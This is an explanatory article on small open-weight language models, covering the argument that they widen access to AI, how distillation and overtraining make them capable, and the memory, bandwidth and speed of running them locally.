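# Open small language models and access to AI: who can run, adapt and build capable systems

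## The argument that small open models widen access

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models, and most people reach them over the internet, on computers that belong to the model's developer or one of its partners. Since 2023 many developers have also let the public download their models, and some of these now run on a good laptop. Supporters think this lets far more people use capable AI, cheaply and privately, and takes some power over the technology away from a few large firms. Critics think the small models are weaker than their test scores suggest, and that a few well-funded developers still decide what everyone else can download.

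### Models, openness and size

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine its output for any given input. During training, software has the model predict each next token (often a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed. Downloads matter because training costs far more than inference. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that the models behind ChatGPT had cost millions of dollars in computing to train. Someone who downloads a trained model avoids that expense and pays only to run it.

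A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. A score means little outside the version of the test that produced it. The small model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in August 2026. The firm has since revised the index, and its page *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the model at 20, which is still well above the median of 11 for its size class.

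Developers release models on different terms. A closed model, such as Claude or GPT, is available only through a service. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone may download. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi as examples. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2, also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study how it was made or try to rebuild it. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much of the data but not all. Full openness is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the training data information required by the standard definition of open source. Users disagree about how much this matters. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online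 forum for people who run models at home, and found both "purists" who reserve the term open source for strict standards and "pragmatists" who welcome any release they can use.

There is no agreed size limit for a "small" model, and the limits in use have tended to rise. CSET used the term for models that run well on a single high-end GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing), typically with fewer than 7 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia's research arm, set the limit at about 10 billion. Artificial Analysis now groups open models of 4 to 40 billion together, and 40 billion is a sensible ceiling because a model of that size fits on one consumer graphics card or a well-equipped laptop after compression, usually by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27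 billion parameters, takes up 55.6 gigabytes as released, but the programmer Simon Willison ran a quantized version of 16.8 gigabytes (*Qwen3.6-27B*, 2026).

An open-weight model can still be too large for an individual to run. Anyone can download Moonshot's *Kimi K3* for free, but its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, by selecting 16 of 896 blocks called experts, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be in memory. The full model takes up about 1.56 terabytes, roughly ninety times the size of the quantized Qwen file. The chipmaker AMD (2026) ran it on eight datacentre GPUs with 288 gibibytes of memory each. A university or a company might own such a machine, but an individual may only be able to run Kimi K3 by paying someone else to host it, which brings back the dependence on a provider that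 downloading the model was supposed to end.

### From LLaMA to the 27-billion-parameter models

Small open models became a serious subject in February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA to researchers. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger. A month later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* (2023) how cheaply others could build on it. They started from 175 instructions with human-written answers, had an OpenAI model generate 52,000 more for under $500, and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in three hours for under $100. Five of the student authors then compared the result blind with the OpenAI model, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. The group acknowledged that this was a limited test. Alpaca's answers also contained made-up facts more often than the OpenAI model's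 did; one gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Vicuna, released the same month, was trained in a similar way on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT.

Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models of 30 billion on tests of common sense and coding. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works through problems at length before it answers, along with small models trained on R1's outputs (a technique called distillation). According to the Nvidia position paper, one of these small models, with 7 billion parameters, outperformed closed models of the previous year such as GPT-4o.

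By 2026 attention had focused on models of around 27 billion parameters. Alibaba said in April that its Qwen3.6-27B beat the company's earlier flagship, an 807-gigabyte download, on all major coding benchmarks. In August its successor scored 52, matching OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Luna and coming within a point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, as Willison noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026).

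### An advocate's case

Results like these encourage people whose main concern is who holds power over AI. One of them is the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel, who argues in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (dated June 2025, though it discusses models from spring 2026) that moving to local open-weight models would be "a meaningful step towards a less dystopian future". He worries that companies will replace workers with AI even when it does the job worse, as long as it is faster and cheaper, and that the workers' pay will go to AI providers instead. He also argues that users lose control, because providers retire versions that people depend on and hide most of how their systems work.

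Raffel concedes that this would not by itself protect anyone's job. He therefore wants models that learn one person's voice, tastes and preferences and stay with that person. Working with someone would then be "the only way to get access to that individual's model", so the model would make its owner more valuable, as long as nobody stole it.

His argument about capability requires only that small models become good enough to help with most work, even if they don't match the best ones. He thinks they are nearly good enough, and cites a Qwen model of 35 billion parameters that Artificial Analysis placed around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He acknowledges that choosing and setting up a local model is still confusing, that people can remove its safety training, and that the best open models come from rich companies that may stop giving them away as costs rise. He would like much more public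 money in the field.

### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the case for small open models makes five claims, and different evidence would break each one.

The argument begins with the claim that small models match large ones on useful tasks. The Nvidia position paper argues this for agents, programs in which a model calls software tools to carry out a job. Most of an agent's requests are narrow and repetitive, so a small model can handle them and a large one can handle the rest. The claim would fail if small models did well on public benchmarks but fell behind on unfamiliar problems, factual questions, or jobs with many steps. Raffel's version, that small models are "good enough", is easier to defend, but it assumes that clients and employers won't come to expect whatever the best model can do.

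The next step in the argument is that capable small models can run on cheap hardware. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, had the model write working software offline on his laptop, a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory, which most households don't own. This step would fail if a suitable machine cost more than years of subscription to a better model, or ran too slowly for people to bother with.

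These two claims also have to hold for the same model at the same settings. Artificial Analysis lists its score for Qwen 3.8 27B at the "extra high" level of reasoning effort, which Willison advises people at home to avoid. At that level, his machine took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes, but the drawing was worse.

The third claim is that small open models let people keep their data private. Raschka, in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, values open weights partly because they let people use AI without handing personal data or intellectual property to a closed lab. The claim would fail if the software around the model sent data out anyway, or if people used the local model for easy questions and sent sensitive, difficult ones to a hosted service. This claim is the easiest to separate from the rest of the argument, because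 a model could widen access even if it leaked data, or keep data private but be too weak to be useful.

Owners can also adapt the model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of a chosen task or style. Raschka mentions Antares 1B, which Cisco made from a small IBM model for cybersecurity work, though Cisco is not a typical owner. The argument is weaker if few individuals have the examples or the skill, if licences forbid the change, or if a well-written request to a larger model works just as well.

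The conclusion is that more people can build capable AI. It could be false even if all the earlier steps were true, because the people who take up local models might be those who already had the skills and the money, or because the advances that improve small models might help the largest developers more. The argument also depends on the unstated premise that someone will keep training good small models and giving them away.

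### What "build" can mean

Much of the disagreement over that conclusion arises because people use "build" to mean at least four different activities. These activities require resources that differ by orders of magnitude.

| Activity | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model | A download, free software and a capable computer | Willison's laptop with Qwen 3.8 27B |
| Adapting a model | Someone else's model, good examples and some GPU time | Alpaca, for under $600 |
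| Training from scratch | A huge body of text, a specialist team and a large cluster of GPUs | The Swiss consortium that, as Mozilla reports, trained a national model on public supercomputers |
| Competing at the frontier | All of that at the largest scale, again and again | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Downloading a small open model lets people run it and start adapting it, but does not make them rivals of the leading labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts even the closest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind those labs in early December 2026. That model belongs to the same giant family as Kimi K3.

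Companies like to call all of this "democratising AI", a phrase that is just as loose. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) separate four aims behind it that sometimes conflict: spreading AI's use, development, profits and governance, meaning the decisions about how people may use, develop and share it.

Downloadable models do more to widen the use of AI than its development, because people can run them without a subscription or a provider's permission. Wider use also requires simple interfaces and, in some regions, better internet access. Sharing models is one of several ways to widen development. Seger and colleagues also list access to computing power, education, tools for people who cannot program, and coordination. Their example of coordination is BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages and that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year with French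 government funding.

Downloading an open model may save someone a subscription, but it gives them no share in AI companies' profits. Seger and colleagues discuss sharing those profits through taxation, philanthropy and a "windfall clause", under which a firm binds itself to donate part of its profits if they ever reach about 1% of the world's economic output.

Open weights can weaken public governance of AI. Someone who downloads a model controls that copy but has no say in what the developer trains next, and one company decides on everyone's behalf whether to release the weights. If the public wanted to restrict a dangerous capability, it could not do so once the weights were open, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Limiting who receives the weights may not prevent this. Meta granted access to LLaMA's weights case by case, and a week later they were on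 a public file-sharing network. Seger and colleagues suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

### The case against

Opponents reply that the best closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks, which leaves open models in what Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, calls "perpetual catch-up". Its post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a developer cannot collect from people who run its model offline. Large models also tend to understand language better than small ones of the same generation, an objection that the Nvidia position paper sets out and then answers. Lee and colleagues found on r/LocalLLaMA that people who run models locally face a steep learning curve and tools that are only partly compatible. Widder, Whittaker and West have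 argued that leading-edge research still needs datacentre-scale computing, however open a release is. On this view, people who download small models get an older level of capability, for as long as a few developers choose to supply it, while whoever owns the most computing power keeps the lead.

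## How a small model is made capable

Developers have two main ways to get more out of a small model. They can train it on the outputs of a stronger model, which is called distillation, or on far more text than a model of its size would seem to need. Alibaba does both with its Qwen models, which largely explains how a model with 27 billion parameters can score close to models with several hundred billion.

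### Matching a teacher's probabilities

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, but ordinary training counts only the token that did come next as right. Suppose the text is "She poured the coffee into the", the next word is "cup", and there are only three words to choose from. A good model might give "cup" a probability of 0.95, "mug" 0.04 and "lake" 0.01. Ordinary training of a student model treats "mug" and "lake" as equally wrong, although "mug" would also make sense.

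Distillation trains a small student model to match all of a larger teacher model's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of a good image classifier, which is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. By matching these probabilities, the student learns how the teacher generalises as well as which answers are right.

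The difficulty is that numbers like 0.04 and 0.01 are too small to have much effect on training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. A model first computes a raw score z for each word, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this gives the usual probabilities, and a higher T makes them more even. At T = 3, the teacher's 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.64, 0.22 and 0.14, an example worked out in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015). The student's probabilities, q, go through the same flattening. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart:

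KL = Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Developers usually combine this with the ordinary objective. The quantity that training pushes down, called the loss, is then:

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × T² × KL

Here λ sets how much weight the teacher gets. The factor T² compensates for the smaller corrections that the KL term produces at higher temperatures.

Suppose a student has the last two words the wrong way round, with 0.95 for "cup", 0.01 for "mug" and 0.04 for "lake". Its ordinary loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, the same as the teacher's, which therefore doesn't reveal the mistake on this sentence. The KL term does capture it, contributing 0.04 at T = 1 and, with the T² factor, 0.34 at T = 3, so the mistake counts about eight times as much at the higher temperature.

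In the original experiment, a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's flattened probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about what a 3 looks like came from the probabilities the large network had assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

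This form of distillation requires the teacher model's output probabilities. A developer has them for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but a closed service may return only text.

### Copying written reasoning

A student can learn from the teacher's written answers alone, training on them as it would on any other text. Stanford trained Alpaca this way in 2023, using short answers from an OpenAI model. DeepSeek used much longer answers from its R1 model, which had learned to work through problems at length by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

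DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company then used R1 to produce 800,000 samples and fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on them. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5% and the 32-billion-parameter model 72.6%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, scored 9.3%.

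The company also tested whether the teacher was necessary by training the same 32-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled model. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the difference is about eight questions, but the distilled model also led on a programming benchmark, by 57.2% to 40.2%. On an easier mathematics test, where both scored above 90%, the gap was under three points.

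Reinforcement learning did even less for some smaller models. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, because their answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics did improve, to 22.3%. This suggests that a small model can learn from its own correct answers, but only if it can already solve some of the problems.

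The comparison shows that copying a good teacher model works better than trying to rediscover its methods, but it doesn't include the cost of making the teacher, R1.

### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student model trained only on text its teacher wrote gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, yet in use it has to continue from whatever it has already written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempts itself. The teacher then computes the probabilities it would have given at each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards those. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer. This difference probably explains much of why on-policy distillation needs less computing.

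Developers often start with copying and then move to correction. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gives a typical set-up, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student first trains on 20,000 solutions from the teacher, then writes four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems. The first stage uses the KL formula above, which penalises the student for missing things the teacher would write, while the second swaps p and q to penalise it for writing things the teacher would not.

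Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a method called strong-to-weak distillation. The company used it to make six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, with a 32-billion-parameter model and a 235-billion-parameter model as teachers. It also compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation by applying each to the 8-billion-parameter model from the same starting point.

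| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours for the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers only | 55.0% | 42.8% | – |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computing. The test covered only mathematics and programming, and the reduction applies only to this late stage of training. As with R1, the figures exclude the computing required for the teachers.

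Alibaba also argues that distillation teaches the student to solve new problems, while reinforcement learning only makes it more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Its evidence is the share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 tries, which rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation and stayed at 90.0% with reinforcement learning. That is one extra question on a 30-question test, and the gain on the 2025 test was also one question, so the idea is plausible but the evidence is thin.

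The teacher can itself be a small model. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's mathematics score from 11.7% to about 30% in 250 training steps, with most of the gain in the first 50. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) applied the method to current models, training Google's small Gemma 4 E4B with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 as its teacher. The training used 32 Nvidia H100 datacentre GPUs, eight of which only generated the student's attempts. This was a research experiment with models Google had already released, and Google's own recipe for E4B may differ.

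### Training on more text than the size calls for

Before any of this, a model goes through pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict general text. For the same amount of computing, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance, and fitted their results to a formula for the final loss:

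L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the model trains on more text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model must be trained on less text.

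The two exponents came out nearly equal. When they are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B / A)^(1/α) for every compute budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), this gives the familiar figure of 20 tokens per parameter if α is about 0.35 and B is about 2.85 times A. Hoffmann's team tested the idea by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which was four times its size and had used the same amount of computing.

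The Chinchilla rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model half the size needs about half the compute to run. That makes it worth training a small model well past the rule's 20 tokens per parameter, which researchers call overtraining.

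The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much more text and computing a smaller model needs. With both exponents at 0.35, a developer who starts from the Chinchilla ratio and wants the same loss from half as many parameters needs 2.5 times as much text and about 25% more computing for training. A model with a quarter as many parameters needs 16 times the text and four times the computing. Below about a seventh of the original size, no amount of text would be enough, because the error due to the model's size alone would be too large. These figures extrapolate a long way from a fitted curve, and better data or distillation can change them, but they show why the first reductions in size take little extra computing and later ones take much more.

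A developer can also keep the training budget fixed and train a smaller, slightly worse model on more data. Going from 20 to 400 training tokens per parameter on the same budget makes the model about 4.5 times smaller. A curve that *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fitted to the Chinchilla results implies that the smaller model's loss would be about 5% higher.

Companies have trained models on far more than 400 tokens per parameter. Meta used about 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Alibaba's training set for Qwen3 had 36 trillion tokens, which would be over 1,100 per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter model if it trained on all of them. When the weights are open, the developer pays for this extra training and everyone who runs the model benefits.

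*Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent models were using about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Some of that growth comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, rather than from training small models for longer. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists DeepSeek-V3 at 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio has also risen in models that use all their parameters for every token. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had 286 training tokens per parameter in 2023, less than a sixth of the figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 a year later.

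Developers can also train on better text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* collects examples of the gains. Ai2's OLMo 3 matched Qwen3-32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages filtered for quality, made training about eight times as efficient per token. BeyondWeb's developers reported 7.7 times faster training on web pages they had systematically rephrased. These projects used different baselines, so their gains can't be multiplied together.

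A small model trained on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, also learns partly from the model that wrote it, even if the process isn't called distillation. Epoch notes that Meta fine-tuned Llama 3.3 on more than 25 million synthetic examples as well as public data.

### Where copying fails

Early models distilled from text looked more capable than they were. After Alpaca and Vicuna appeared, many people in the industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations and answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and programming, the models did no better than before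 fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. One answered a technical question about machine learning with a tidy overview, a list of differences and a summary, but almost all of it was wrong. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss this. Imitation worked far better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs in the style of one factual test brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. The researchers concluded that open developers should put their effort into better base models.

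DeepSeek's results less than two years later seem to contradict this, but by then the base models were better and the training samples were different. Meta trained the largest LLaMA on about 1.4 trillion tokens, while Alibaba used up to 18 trillion for the Qwen2.5 models. R1's samples included its reasoning steps, so a student model could learn a method as well as a style.

The older finding about knowledge still seems to hold. DeepSeek's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but lost to it on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 33.8% to 49.9%. Learning to reason at length helped it much more with competition mathematics than with questions that also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

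Very small models can also have trouble learning from a stronger model's reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, comparing long, reflective solutions with short ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 27.0% on five mathematics tests after training on the long solutions and 34.2% after training on the short ones. At 32 billion parameters, the long solutions gave the better result, 73.0% compared with 59.3%. For Qwen models, the advantage shifted from short to long solutions between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.9% after training on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short, which was better than either kind alone.

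More data might remove much of this problem. Li's team also trained the 3-billion-parameter model on solutions from a distilled version of R1, and it got 50.7% on the MATH benchmark. DeepSeek trained its own student, half that size, on 800,000 samples, and it got 83.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from that benchmark. The test sets and starting models differed, so comparing the scores doesn't isolate the effect of data. Either way, the problem matters more for models meant for phones than for those of around 27 billion parameters.

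### Why small models usually need large ones

Distillation appears to need little compute partly because someone has already trained the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, based mainly at Apple, studied when it is still worthwhile if the teacher's training compute is counted. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned to match the teacher's probabilities from the beginning of pretraining, a method Google has used for its Gemma models.

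"Distillation Scaling Laws" found that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. The student's training budget must stay below a limit that rises with the student's size, because ordinary training catches up when there is enough text. The teacher must also already exist or have another use. A developer that wants one small model and has no teacher would do better to train that model directly.

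Even an existing teacher adds to the computing needed, because it has to process every token that the student trains on. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it takes about three times as much computing as training the student. A better teacher improves the student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student can no longer match the teacher's predictions closely, and its own get worse. The study measured how well models predict ordinary web text, so its exact limits may not apply to the later reasoning stages that DeepSeek and Alibaba distilled.

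These conditions favour companies that already have a large model. A company that has trained a flagship model for its customers can use it as the teacher for a family of small models at little extra cost, as Alibaba did. Anyone else has to train a teacher, download an open-weight one or buy text from a closed service whose terms may forbid training other models on it. A giant open model like Kimi K3 could therefore matter to people who will never run it, because a university or company can use it to teach smaller models for them to run.

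Some good small models are trained without a larger teacher. Qwen3-32B went through Alibaba's full reinforcement learning process instead of strong-to-weak distillation. It scored 81.4% on AIME 2024 and then served as a teacher itself. Even so, its training began with worked solutions from an earlier Qwen model of the same size, and a 72-billion-parameter model helped select the problems and grade some of its answers. Alibaba says the full process takes about ten times as much compute as distillation, which gives most developers good reason to use a larger teacher. DeepSeek, which had just shown how much a small model can gain by copying a large one, still thought that going beyond human intelligence might take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

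## Running a small model on one's own computer: memory, speed and price

A computer needs enough memory to hold a downloaded model in order to run it. How fast the model generates text depends mostly on how quickly the computer can read that memory, and much less on how fast it can calculate. Anyone can work out whether a model will fit and how fast it will run before buying a machine. In 2026, suitable machines have become expensive because the price of memory has risen steeply.

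### How much memory a model needs

The amount of memory is roughly:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8 + working memory

Alibaba publishes its 27-billion-parameter models at 16 bits per parameter, so they should take up 54 gigabytes, close to the 55.6 gigabytes of the Qwen3.6-27B release. At 4 bits per parameter, they should take up 13.5 gigabytes. The quantized file that Willison downloaded was larger, at 16.8 gigabytes, or about 5 bits per parameter, because the format stores some extra numbers and keeps part of the model at higher precision.

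Quantization rounds a model's parameters. Four bits can distinguish at most 16 values, so in a simple 4-bit version, the software splits the parameters into small blocks and spaces 16 values evenly across each block's range. If the parameters in one block run from −0.15 to 0.15, the available values are 0.02 apart, and the software stores a parameter of 0.043 as 0.05. It also has to store extra numbers that record the block's range. With 8 bits there would be 256 values, and the largest possible rounding error would be 17 times smaller.

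Models tolerate this rounding surprisingly well, because each step adds up the contributions of thousands of parameters, and errors in one direction partly cancel errors in the other. But one unusually large parameter stretches the range of its block and makes the rounding coarser for every other parameter in it. Good formats therefore use small blocks, and use more bits for the most sensitive parts of the model.

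How much rounding worsens the answers depends on the model and the method, and a benchmark score reflects the loss in a given file only if the tester ran that file. Willison tested only a 4-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, so his results include any loss from rounding but don't measure it. Pedal Assist Coding's *Qwen 3.8* (2026), a developer's account of programming with the model, covers a 4-bit and an 8-bit version but compares only their speed.

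The working memory in the formula grows with the length of the text. For every token so far, the model keeps some intermediate results, which programmers call the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. Its size is:

cache in bytes = tokens × layers × 2 × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. Attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier tokens, is split into parallel parts called heads, and each key-value head stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The model card for Qwen 3.8 27B lists 64 layers. Sixteen of them use full attention, and the other 48 keep a summary of fixed size. Each full-attention layer has 4 key-value heads, each list holds 256 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes, so every token of text takes up 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes.

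The cache for a text of 8,192 tokens therefore needs only half a gigabyte. For the longest text the model can handle without special settings, 262,144 tokens, the cache needs 17 gigabytes. That is as much as the quantized model, and the two together would fill a 32-gigabyte graphics card. If all 64 layers used full attention, the cache for a text of that length would need 69 gigabytes. Memory use on long texts matters particularly for coding agents, which read many files before they write anything.

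### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

For each token that a model writes, the processor has to read all the active parameters from memory. Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) gives the rule that follows from this:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from memory each second. Nvidia's product page for its fastest gaming card, *GeForce RTX 5090*, lists 32 gigabytes of memory on a 512-bit connection. Each of the 512 lines carries 28 gigabits a second, according to the hardware database TechPowerUp, so the card can read 512 × 28 / 8 = 1,792 gigabytes a second. That limits a 17-gigabyte model to about 105 tokens a second.

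The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work, has 128 gigabytes of memory, four times as much as the gaming card. But Nvidia's *Hardware Overview* gives its memory bandwidth as 273 gigabytes a second, so the same model can't generate more than 16 tokens a second on it. The Spark can hold much larger models than the gaming card, but it runs any model that fits on both at less than a sixth of the card's speed.

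This rule also explains the appeal of mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion of them for each token. At the same compression as the 27-billion-parameter model, it would take up about 22 gigabytes of memory instead of 17. But the processor would read only about 1.9 gigabytes per token, a ninth as much as with the smaller model.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Ceiling with 27 billion parameters, all active | Ceiling with 3 billion active |
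|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 105 tokens a second | 950 tokens a second |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 819 | 48 | 430 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 273 | 16 | 145 |
| AMD "Gorgon Halo" | 256 | 15 | 135 |

Real speeds are lower. Independent testers measured about 212 gigabytes a second, rather than the theoretical 256, on AMD's previous chip, which has the same memory connection as Gorgon Halo. The processor also has to read the KV cache for every token, so a text of maximum length would cut the RTX 5090's ceiling for Qwen 3.8 27B from 105 tokens a second to about 52. At hundreds of tokens a second, other delays that the formula ignores start to matter.

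After Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 27B, users on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, asked for a version with 3 billion active parameters. Some wanted it because they had little graphics memory, and one because the 27B model kept crashing an RTX 5090's driver. This faster design is no longer necessarily weaker. In Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a comparison of small open-weight models, Qwen4 35B A3B shares first place, ahead of Qwen 3.8 27B.

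### What it is like to use one

Willison tested Qwen 3.8 27B on a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark in August 2026, two days after its release, and got between 15 and 30 tokens a second. The bottom of that range is about what the formula predicts for the Spark. At the time, OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Sol generated 74 tokens a second and its hosted GPT-5.6 Luna generated 184.

Waiting time depends on how many tokens the model writes as well as on its speed per token, and Qwen 3.8 writes a great many. With the default reasoning setting, the drawing of a pelican that took 21 minutes used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the drawing. With reasoning off, the model wrote 3,715 tokens in all. Willison first had to raise the program's 8,192-token limit on text length, because the model was using all of it on reasoning about ordinary requests. When he asked for a picture of a circle, it spent several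 minutes planning and then produced an elaborate animation.

Turning reasoning off can make the model's output worse. Willison asked the model for a web page that draws labelled boxes around objects in a photograph. With full reasoning, it built a working tool from a single request and added a demonstration scene he hadn't asked for. Without reasoning, it made a page that looked fine but put the boxes in the wrong places. He thought a few more requests would probably have fixed it.

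The model also worked inside a coding agent. Willison chose one called Pi because its built-in instructions are short, which suits small models. He asked it how logging in worked in Datasette, one of his own projects. It read several of the project's files and gave an answer he called "very solid". It then wrote and tested a small program to convert the record of that session into a readable document. One experienced programmer chose these few tasks, but they cover the basic things a coding agent has to do.

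The developer at Pedal Assist Coding tried longer programming jobs on a Mac Studio with 64 gigabytes of memory. The code was somewhere between that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet in quality, and better than that of any local model the developer had used before. But the work took 15 to 20 times as long as with Sonnet. The output speed seemed reasonable for a local model, but the model produced so many reasoning tokens that the jobs took much longer. The 4-bit version wasn't noticeably faster than the 8-bit one, although by the formula it could run nearly twice as fast.

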